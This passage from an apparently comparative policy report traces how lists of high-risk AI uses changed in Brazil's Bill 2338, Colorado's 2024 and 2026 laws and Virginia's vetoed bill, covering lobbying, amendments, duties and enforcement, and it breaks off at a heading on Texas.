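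Most entries had no conditions. The biometrics entry was just "biometric identification systems", so it could have covered the face scanner at an apartment block as well as a police camera. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, applied the bill to 110 Brazilian AI initiatives and found that 35% could count as high-risk. The European study it used as a model had found 18% under the EU's rules. The samples differ, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much broader the Brazilian list was, but 35% is far above the 5% to 15% that the European Commission had used in its cost estimate.

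Before selling any AI system, a provider would have had to assess its risk level and keep a record. The regulator could have reclassified the system and penalised a provider whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful. Article 18 would also have required the regulator to update the list whenever a new use met at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, effects on a vulnerable group or harm that was hard to reverse, after consulting the public and any sector regulator concerned. Unlike the European Commission, Brazil's regulator could have added uses in any field and added to the banned practices.

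### The list disappears and comes back

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, with Carlos Viana as chair and Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes published a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 that had no list of high-risk uses. Instead, a new network of regulators, known by its Portuguese initials SIA, would decide which systems were high-risk according to 13 criteria. Canada's original bill had left that decision to the cabinet.

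Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of more than 50 digital rights groups, asked for the list back in a submission it signed with five allied groups on 9 May. The groups argued that protection in areas such as education and work should not depend on later agreements, and that the change would leave Brazilians with fewer guarantees than Europeans. They also pointed out that one of the 13 criteria, biometric identification, was a use and not a criterion. Their proposed list had only ten entries because they wanted to ban biometric identification in public spaces and predictive policing outright. The same week, the consumer group Idec (2024) objected that the text did not treat credit scoring as high-risk.

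Gomes restored the list in a report dated June 2024, which was reprinted in the Senate's agenda for the committee meeting of 18 June (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião*, 2024). In the report he thanks about thirty organisations, including the Coalition, for their contributions, but does not say who persuaded him to bring the list back.

It does explain how Gomes answered two amendments from Viana, the committee's chair. He rejected one that would have abolished the regulator's power to update the list, arguing that new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. The other would have taken credit assessment off the list and limited the biometrics entry to criminal investigation and public security. Gomes kept credit assessment, saying it "undeniably" had serious consequences for the people assessed, but narrowed the biometrics entry, saying the mass use of biometrics had not,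 as a rule, shown the potential for significant harm.

The committee did not vote in June or July. Viana postponed the July vote, and Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed resistance on the right and lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the main industrial lobby. The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) criticised Gomes's 4 July version as extremely complex and preferred general principles. Gomes presented another version on 28 November and a supplement on 3 December. By then senators had filed 198 amendments, four of which they later withdrew, according to Senate committee records. The committee approved the text unanimously on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December.

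### From fourteen entries to twelve

Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, compared the late-November text with the one the committee approved on 5 December and reported that the twelve entries did not change. Both work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped the jurists draft the bill and supported its passage, so they are well informed but not neutral. The last column of the table follows their summary, which matches the entries the Coalition later quoted from the text the Senate passed. The middle column shows changes in the rapporteur's drafts.

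| Use | As filed, May 2023 | Rapporteur's drafts, April to early December 2024 | Passed by the Senate, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety devices | Conditions in place by late November | Only with a significant risk to physical safety or of unlawful or abusive interruption of essential services, and only if the system is decisive |
| Education | Admission, evaluation, monitoring | Conditions in place by late November | Only if a determining factor in admission or decisive for academic progress; monitoring, unless solely for safety |
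| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, termination, task allocation, monitoring | Task allocation gone by late November | Recruitment, promotion, termination, evaluation of performance and behaviour |
| Essential services and benefits | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Credit assessment | Listed | Kept in June; gone by late November | Not listed |
| Emergency services | Dispatch and priorities | Reworded | Classifying calls and setting priorities |
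| Courts | Any system used in the administration of justice | Conditions in place by late November | Only with a risk to individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks excluded |
| Autonomous vehicles | If they may endanger people | Narrowed by late November | Only in public areas and with a significant risk to people |
| Health | All applications | April: only with a risk to physical integrity | Help with diagnosis and procedures, with a significant risk to physical or mental health |
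| Biometrics | All identification | Cut back in June | Emotion recognition |
| Risk that a person will offend | Listed | Banned from April | Banned |
| Crime analytics | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Evidence, and predicting offences by profiling | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Migration | Migration management and border control | Narrowed by late November | Assessing who may enter the country |
| Social media algorithms | Not listed | Added, then removed in early December | Not listed |
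| **Total entries** | **14** | | **12** |

### "Determining factor" and "significant risk"

The list narrowed by more than the drop from fourteen entries to twelve, because Gomes also added conditions to entries that remained. Some of these conditions concern how much the AI output influences a decision. If a university uses AI to rank applicants and admits the top 200, the system is plainly a determining factor. If it selects by examination marks and uses AI only to pick out essays for a second reading, it can argue that the system is outside the list, although the bill as filed covered both uses.

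This resembles the "purely accessory" test that the EU's Council adopted in 2022. Estonia objected that a seller cannot know how customers will use its software, and that objection applies here too.

Other conditions concern how likely or serious the harm is. The vehicles entry now excludes machines that work only on private land, such as a driverless tractor on a farm. The infrastructure entry combines both kinds of condition and also requires the interruption of a service to be unlawful or abusive. If faulty AI cut off a town's water by accident, the operator could argue that the interruption was neither.

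The employment entry has no such condition. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore on the list whether the employer follows the ranking or only consults it. Removing task allocation was the only change that narrowed the entry, and it matters more to delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which use software to assign work, than to recruiters.

It is hard to establish who wrote the conditions. An amendment in the files of the Senado Federal proposed additions to the opening of the high-risk article and to the infrastructure entry, in wording close to what the Senate passed. But Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), the English version of an investigation by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, found that amendments don't reliably show who wrote them. Sources in the Senate called it "common knowledge" that technology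 companies were drafting them for senators. The Senate refused to release the visitor lists for the committee's last meetings, citing the visitors' privacy.

### Credit, health, policing and biometrics

Viana's amendment is the clearest recorded request to remove credit assessment from the list. Gomes rejected that part of the amendment in June, but the entry was gone by late November, and Zanatta and Rielli do not explain the reversal. In his June report, Gomes thanked the banks' federation Febraban and Zetta, an association of digital finance companies, for their contributions. On 5 December he named Febraban among the bill's supporters. The banks had an obvious interest in the deletion, but their support for the bill does not prove that they brought it about.

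As filed, the bill let anyone affected by an AI decision ask for an explanation. In the Senate's text, only people affected by high-risk systems have the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to a human review. Credit scoring is not on the Senate's list, so someone refused a loan because of an AI score would have to rely on Brazil's data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including credit profiles. That right may not apply if a bank employee signs off on the refusal.

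CNSaúde, which represents private health-care businesses, also backed the final text. The original health entry could have covered an insurer's software for approving treatment and a hospital's system for managing waiting lists. The final entry covers help with diagnosis and medical procedures, so such software would count as high-risk only if it fell under the entry on essential services. The Coalition had opposed an earlier version of this limit in May 2024, arguing that nobody can cleanly separate managing care from risks to patients. It cited an automated formula that calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and kept them at the end of the transplant queue for years.

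The changes on policing both tightened and loosened the rules. From April 2024, Gomes's drafts banned systems that assess people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. But the high-risk list still includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict an offence by profiling individuals. The two provisions overlap, so an authority could claim that its system is high-risk rather than banned. The Coalition therefore wants to delete that part of the entry. The original list also covered estimates of who might become a victim of crime, which the ban does not mention.

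The Senate's text bans live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for some criminal investigations, missing persons, suspects caught in the act and fugitives. The bill as filed would have allowed police to use such systems only if another federal law specifically provided for it and a court authorised it. The Senate's text drops the requirement for another law. The Coalition complains that the exceptions are in a "normative limbo", because the bill does not give them a risk level or say which governance rules apply. Emotion recognition is the only biometric use still on the high-risk list. Biometric identification was removed from the list, but public authorities that use it must still carry out an impact assessment under a separate article.

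### Social media algorithms and Article 77

In June 2024, Gomes wrote that recommendation systems on large platforms needed special care because they could skew political debate and confine users to groups of like-minded people. The list gained an entry on them that year. It covered systems that select and distribute content on a large scale to maximise the time people spend on a service, if they might seriously endanger freedom of expression, access to information or other rights. The European Parliament had proposed a similar entry in 2023, but it was dropped in negotiations.

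In early December, Gomes accepted an amendment from Marcos Rogério, a senator from his party, that deleted the entry. Opposition senators feared that the bill's references to "information integrity", meaning an environment of reliable, diverse and accurate information, would lead to censorship on social networks. Núcleo reported that lobbying by the large platforms amplified this fear. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders attributed the deletion to pressure from technology companies and far-right parties.

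Gomes made two further changes that prevent regulators from reversing the deletion. One was to Article 15 (originally Article 18), which lets regulators identify new high-risk uses. Until December, the bill allowed them to add a use because of its risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes removed this criterion, citing the need to guarantee freedom of expression.

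The other was a new Article 77, under which only "specific legislation" may regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression might be affected, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. The regulators therefore need a separate law to cover recommendation systems, which they could otherwise have tried to list under one of the remaining criteria, for example because the systems affect vulnerable groups such as children.

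One can reasonably argue for a separate law, since a regulator with power over recommendation systems could influence what people see. Meta had made a similar argument in Canada. But platforms had openly opposed Brazil's main bill on online disinformation, so the article left the question to a law that might never pass. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a set of briefings for deputies that the Coalizão Direitos na Rede began in 2025, asked the Chamber to restore the entry and argued that governing an AI system is different from regulating platforms.

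### What the regulators can still add

Article 15 otherwise survived a long dispute. The CNI and technology companies wanted a closed list, so that only uses named in the law would be high-risk. President Lula's government officially wanted regulators to be able to add uses, although its industry ministry argued for more legal certainty to attract investment. Gomes kept the list open. The industry ministry told Núcleo that it had received the CNI's suggestions and the Senate had not fully accepted them.

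The power to add uses has moved from a single new agency to the members of the SIA, which include the central bank and the health and telecoms regulators. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the SIA. The members may add a use after considering how likely and how serious its effects on people would be. Adding a use requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, and sector regulators decide the technical details in their own markets.

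This makes the deletion of credit assessment less final than the deletion of social media algorithms. The regulators could put credit back on the list without a vote in Congress if it met the criteria. The central bank's attitude would matter a great deal, and banks could object during the consultation.

### Changes to duties

Some of the hardest bargaining was over duties, which can change without affecting which systems are high-risk. On 28 November, at the CNI's request, Gomes removed rules to limit mass layoffs and a right for workers to take part in assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights. Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers, and CUT, the country's largest union confederation, had opposed the CNI and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, in this dispute. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), issued on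 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil called the result a setback for workers' rights but backed the text. Rogério tried to remove the remaining worker provisions, which mostly require the authorities to write guidelines with the labour ministry, but Gomes refused.

The ranking tool is still high-risk, and its developer or the employer must still carry out an impact assessment, but employees have no right to take part.

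The preliminary assessment also became optional. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed that companies "may", rather than must, classify their systems before selling them, and the Senate's text uses the same verb. The text treats the assessment as good practice that can bring benefits, such as priority when the authorities check compliance. A listed system is high-risk whether or not anyone assesses it, but a company that skips the assessment may not realize this, and a regulator will have no record to check. The Coalition wants the duty restored, with simpler rules or an exemption for small firms.

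In December Gomes also deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and information integrity before releasing a system commercially.

Artists campaigned on copyright, a separate issue from the high-risk list. Musicians and actors including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres signed a letter to senators, and the committee kept articles requiring developers to disclose the protected works they use and pay for them. Rogério's amendment to remove the copyright provisions failed, and Pacheco rejected attempts to postpone the final vote. The campaign probably helped the list indirectly by giving senators a popular reason to pass the bill. It also gave technology companies another reason to oppose the bill. Business associations, including the software association ABES, warned in a statement that the copyright rules could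 make AI development in Brazil unfeasible.

### The Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). The Chamber set up a special committee on 20 May, with Luisa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee had ten plenary sessions to give its opinion, according to the blog of Brownpipe, a data protection company. It instead spent the rest of 2025 on hearings and submissions.

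In August the Coalition asked it to put credit scoring and recommendation systems back on the list, to ban emotion recognition in public places except for supervised therapeutic use, and to remove the exclusion for administrative tasks in the courts. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, published a study of the bill the same month. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, later sent recommendations on the risk categories and urged deputies to keep the bill's focus on fundamental rights.

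In December 2025 the executive sent Congress a companion bill to set up the system of regulators. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that organise federal agencies, so companies could have challenged a system created by a senator's bill. The list in Bill 2338 would have little effect without that system, because the regulators would interpret the entries, add new ones and enforce the duties.

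The Chamber then planned to vote in May 2026 but missed its dates. On 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Without one, the Senate could reject the Chamber's changes and restore its own list.

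Other bills moved faster. On 23 June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes audits for algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions, both of which also appear in debates about high-risk systems.

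Ribeiro was still promoting the AI bill in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The Chamber did not vote on the bill before the October elections. By the start of that month it had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described the bill as still before the Chamber on 5 November. In early December the Chamber finished voting on a different technology bill, about competition in digital markets.

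The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Canada's bill died when its parliamentary session ended, but under the Chamber's rules a bill that comes from the Senate carries over to the next legislature. The special committee would be dissolved, and the newly elected deputies would have to decide how to continue. Copyright may delay them more than the list of high-risk uses. After the Senate vote, *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill*, from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, predicted a tougher battle in the Chamber.

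## Colorado: a list of decisions enacted and replaced, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's legislature passed its list of decisions in May 2024, seven months before Brazil's Senate did, and Governor Jared Polis signed it into law. Legislators postponed the start once and then replaced the statute in May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to apply, so no company ever had to comply with it. The new law kept seven of the eight kinds of decision on the list. But it applies only when an AI output has more influence on a decision than the old law required, and it drops most of the duties, including the impact assessment.

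### Ten kinds of decision become eight

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, wrote *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in parallel with a Connecticut senator, hoping that other states or Congress would copy it. The bill listed "consequential decisions", whereas the EU's Annex III lists tasks that AI performs. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to something, or on its cost or terms. The table compares the bill as introduced, the text that the General Assembly sent to the governor, and the replacement it passed in 2026, Senate Bill 26-189.

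| Decisions about | Bill as introduced, 2024 | Signed May 2024 | Signed May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrolment or opportunity | Same | Same |
| Employment | Employment or opportunity | Same | Only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |
| Finance | Financial or lending service | Same | Same |
| Health care | Listed | Same | Same heading, but most providers and health plans exempt |
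| Housing | Listed | Same | Lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado |
| Insurance | Listed | Same | Names underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims |
| Government | Any government service | Essential services only | Adds public benefits, including eligibility and renewal |
| Legal services | Listed | Same | Dropped |
| Criminal justice | "Criminal justice remedy" | Dropped | Not listed |
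| Essential goods and services | Listed | Dropped | Not listed |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **7** |

Criminal justice and essential goods came off the list within weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, a substitute text drafted for the Judiciary Committee, still included both but defined them more exactly, as sentencing, plea, parole and release decisions and as utilities such as electricity, water and internet access. The version the General Assembly printed after the Senate's second reading on 2 May included neither, and the drafts do not show who asked for the deletions. A risk score used at a parole hearing therefore fell outside Colorado's law, whereas nine of the 25 uses on the EU's list concern police and border authorities.

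The Senate shortened the list but widened the law's reach within the remaining areas. The bill as introduced covered only systems that someone had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions, and only if the output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. It probably would not have covered an employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. The signed law covered any AI system that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The Senate also dropped the exceptions for preparatory tasks and for improving finished human work, two of the four that the bill shared with the EU's Article 6(3).

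The signed law omitted the duties on general-purpose models and on AI-generated content that were in the bill as introduced. "This bill started with a much broader scope," Rodriguez told the Senate, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

### What the 2024 law would have required

A substantial factor was an AI-generated factor that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome", even if it did not do so. The definition also included any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision.

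The law excluded eighteen technologies from its high-risk category, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, and chatbots with a policy against harmful content. The exclusions applied only when the technology was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. On a plain reading, they removed nothing from the category, because a system that was not a substantial factor was already not high-risk.

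The exemptions for industries had a larger effect. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms was treated as complying. So was a bank or credit union if its regulator examined it under AI rules at least as strict. Systems approved by federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration were exempt. Most work for the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA was also exempt, unless the AI affected jobs or housing. Anyone who claimed an exemption had to prove that it applied.

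The law's main duty was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. A company that met the law's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this.

The requirements for deployers included a risk-management programme and an impact assessment, which had to be repeated at least every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance measures, analyse the risk of discrimination and explain how the company was reducing it. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public could not obtain it from the state under the open records law. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme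 and the assessment if it did not train the system on its own data and met a few other conditions.

### Two years of pressure to reopen it

The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, although the governor's office had asked Rodriguez to set up a task force instead. Polis signed it "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he worried about the effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024) and about a patchwork of state laws. According to Pluribus News, he called the law a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. His reported complaints concerned the burden on companies and the lack of a federal law, not any particular decision on the list. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

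A week later the lenders' association AFSA and other trade groups wrote to Polis that most of their concerns "remain unaddressed" (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)). The Colorado Sun reported that by mid-June Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly promised to revise the law, starting with the definition of high-risk systems.

Industry requests became specific in December 2024, before a state task force. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) asked for tighter definitions of "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, the industry group TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The groups also wanted companies to have a chance to fix violations before facing penalties and no duty to report themselves to the attorney general. They proposed replacing the right to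 appeal with a way to report concerns to the attorney general. A technology industry draft from the same day would have limited "housing" to buying or renting a primary residence, and appears to have struck out legal services. The 2026 law made much the same changes to both entries. The software trade group BSA (2024) proposed tying the high-risk definition to a system's intended purpose.

In a letter, Consumer Reports and its allies, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, urged legislators to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices to consumers and the impact assessments, all of which the industry disliked.

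Rodriguez introduced an amending bill late in the 2025 session, but it died in committee in May. Legislators took up the law again at a special session in August. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that favours light regulation, asked for a pause because it said the law would cover "everyday, low-risk tools" and create recurring paperwork. It cited the state task force, which had found that both key definitions needed clarifying and had reported consensus on streamlining the assessments, but not on abolishing them. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so they only postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. By January 2026 the mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs had also criticised the law, according to Complete Colorado (2026), a news site that quoted an analyst at the free-market Independence Institute.

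According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), an order President Trump signed in December 2025 treated Colorado's law as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. The specific objection in the order was that the ban on algorithmic discrimination might push AI models into giving false results, not that a state had named hiring or lending as high-risk decisions. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, asked a federal court to find the law unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side.

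The timing limits how much of the new law can be attributed to the order or the lawsuit. The governor's working group began before the order and published its proposal in March 2026, before the lawsuit. The legislature changed some terms, but the new law's main terms came from that proposal. The lawsuit may have helped to hurry the bill through, since 30 June was close. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the bill was introduced on 1 May and passed on 12 May, and the governor signed it two days later. Several Republican senators sponsored it.

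### The two laws side by side

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
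| Public statement on high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, limits, data, and tests for performance and bias | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions |
| Notice before the decision | Normally direct to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and how the AI contributed | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; more on request |
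| Wrong personal data | Opportunity to correct it | Opportunity to correct it |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a violation | No fixed period; a defence for companies that found and fixed the problem themselves | 60 days until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |

Only the attorney general can enforce either law, and neither lets individuals sue for breaches of its duties.

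The replacement is stricter on a few points. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology, whether or not it uses AI, that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. A lender's fixed scoring formula, which might have fallen outside the EU Council's 2022 definition, is now covered in Colorado. Banks lost their conditional exemption, although a lender can meet the notice requirements with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if it contains the necessary information. A human reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system's output.

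The new exclusions apply under every heading, so they narrow the law more than these points widen it. They cover advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention, routine scheduling and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. A system that decides who sees a job advert is therefore outside Colorado's law, while the EU lists targeted job adverts as high-risk. Databases and calculators are now excluded without the condition that left the 2024 exclusions with no effect, and it could be disputed whether a ranking tool built on a database is excluded too.

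The health-care heading changed most. The law exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, doctors and health plans. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and explain the AI's role if it helps to decide eligibility for financial assistance. The law still covers their hiring decisions and those of insurers, which otherwise keep their exemption. The health-care heading now applies mainly to businesses outside HIPAA and to providers operating from outside Colorado.

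### The ranking tool under both laws

To meet the new threshold, "materially influence", an output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that an output could have altered the result.

In this example, the two employers that buy the same ranking tool each have 200 staff, and the first interviews only the top ten names. Under the 2024 law, that employer would have needed a risk programme and a yearly impact assessment. It would also have had to tell applicants about the tool beforehand and give rejected applicants the main reasons and a chance to appeal. The vendor would have had to document how it tested for bias. Under the 2026 law, the employer must post a notice, describe the tool's role to rejected applicants within 30 days, and offer corrections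 and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The 2026 law does not require anyone to test the ranking for bias before it is used.

At the other employer, recruiters look at the ranking only after choosing whom to interview. The 2024 law would probably have covered this too, because the ranking could have changed their minds. The new law covers it only if the ranking does affect the outcome, so the same tool might be covered for one vacancy and not for the next. The employer has to give notice before the decision, when it cannot yet know whether the ranking will affect it. Posting a notice is easy, so a cautious employer will probably post one every time.

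A rejected applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but the law does not require correction of "opinions, predictions, scores". An employer that rejected 2,000 people might also argue that reviewing every application by hand is not commercially reasonable.

The law states that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, each according to its share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. These provisions may make it easier for applicants to bring a claim against a software vendor, even though the vendor is not their employer. But applicants must first suspect discrimination, and without impact assessments they and the attorney general will have less evidence.

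### How much of the list survived

Colorado's 2026 law dropped impact assessments, along with the risk programme and yearly review that went with them, although the task force had reported agreement only on streamlining. Whether the state kept its list is less straightforward.

The first half is true of the headings but only partly true of what they cover. Education, lending and government services are roughly as broad as before, while employment and housing are narrower. The insurance heading has little effect on insurers under either law, the health care heading no longer covers most of the institutions it did, and legal services have been dropped. The higher threshold and the new exclusions also remove some systems from every remaining area.

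The headings may have lasted partly because the duties attached to them were reduced. In 2024, being on the list meant a compliance programme, and in 2026 it mostly means notices, records and a review on request. Industry groups therefore had less reason to fight over each entry, and the list might not have survived if the assessment had still been required.

### Refinement or retreat

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description fits the notices and reviews after a decision fairly well, but it fits the loss of the reasonable-care duty poorly, since the purpose of that duty was to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the statute as the product of several years of negotiation between people who wanted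 more regulation and people who feared the costs. Sponsors of the 2024 law also led its replacement, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad bipartisan support. The new law's practical advantage for companies is that they can post notices and answer requests without having to predict every form of discrimination their software might cause.

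The result falls well short of what consumer groups had asked legislators to keep. Legislators weakened the notices, narrowed the definition of covered systems in most respects, and dropped the impact assessments. In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the state to strengthen the rules that will implement the law, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing.

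The critics have the stronger argument about prevention. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for discrimination before and during a system's use, while the new law mostly gives people ways to respond afterwards. But the 2024 protections never applied to anyone, and their postponement in 2025 suggests that, without the new law, they might have been changed or delayed again rather than taking effect in June 2026.

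### The rules and the lawsuit at the end of 2026

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Rules on "materially influence" are optional, but Weiser's office chose to write them. Its draft of 11 August offered a "low" and a "high" version of what counts as a non-trivial factor, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The choice between them could decide whether the law applies to the employer whose recruiters glance at the ranking after choosing. The interim draft of 6 October added the presumption the US Chamber of Commerce attacked as broader than the statute.

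Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The state answered that it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied for the Chamber that this statement was not binding. He expected the final rules only shortly before the law took effect, and asked for at least twelve months after their publication, a grace period, or staged dates. He also asked for an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses.

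The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. With that budget, the department will probably bring few cases, so companies' interpretation of the threshold will matter more than the attorney general's.

The xAI case remained open, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that it might delay the new law's start. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended while the case continued. The suspension had no practical effect in 2026 because neither law yet applied. The suit targeted the 2024 statute, and the legislature has repealed the discrimination duty that the president's order singled out, so xAI would have to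 argue against a different, milder law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's column for privacy professionals, *A view from DC* (2026), still told companies to prepare for 1 January.

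## Virginia, Texas, Connecticut and California, 2023 to 2026

Legislators in Virginia, Texas, Connecticut and California proposed lists of consequential decisions much like Colorado's, and none of those lists became law in its original form. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that both chambers passed. In Texas, the sponsor withdrew his list and wrote a different kind of law. Connecticut's legislature limited its list to employment decisions after two broader bills died. California's legislature did not pass its broad bills, but the state's privacy agency adopted a shorter list by regulation.

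The bills resemble one another partly because their sponsors worked together. The Texas sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, served on an informal group of state policymakers with the Connecticut senator James Maroney, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*. Maroney's bill of February 2024 listed the same ten kinds of decision as the Colorado bill introduced that spring.

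### Virginia: a high threshold and a veto

Virginia's General Assembly passed House Bill 2094, sponsored by the Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, by narrow margins on 20 February 2025. The bill, reprinted in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*, listed nine kinds of decision: release from prison or court supervision, education, access to employment, lending and other financial services, health care, housing, insurance, marital status and legal services. It had no separate category for government services. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, and a wilful violation would have carried a penalty of up to $10,000.

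The bill's list of high-risk uses was long, but its threshold for AI's influence on a decision was high. It covered a system only if someone "specifically intended" it to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one, according to Williams Mullen, a Virginia law firm. An employer that ranked CVs with a general-purpose chatbot would probably not have been covered. The bill also defined "substantial factor" much more narrowly than Colorado's 2024 law did. The AI output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, which meant that no person had reviewed it or given it meaningful consideration. A company that interviewed only the ten highest-ranked applicants might have been covered, but one whose recruiters read every CV would not have been.

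Even the employment heading was flawed, because the bill protected "consumers", a term that excluded people acting in an employment context. The employment law firm Ogletree concluded that job applicants were ostensibly protected anyway, since the bill also listed access to employment.

The narrow wording did not win over business, and it lost the bill support from consumer groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin the day before final passage to ask for a veto. It argued that nobody had properly analysed how the liability and impact assessment provisions would affect small businesses, and that states should rely on existing law first. EPIC, which had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes and exemptions would have made the law "almost meaningless in practice".

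Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. He called its framework rigid in a fast-moving industry and said it put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments (TCAI's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*). Compliance would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). The reported objections are to the cost and design of the duties, not to any particular entry on the list. Youngkin could have sent the bill back with amendments but rejected it outright. The House of Delegates sustained the veto on 2 April.

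### Texas: intent replaces the list

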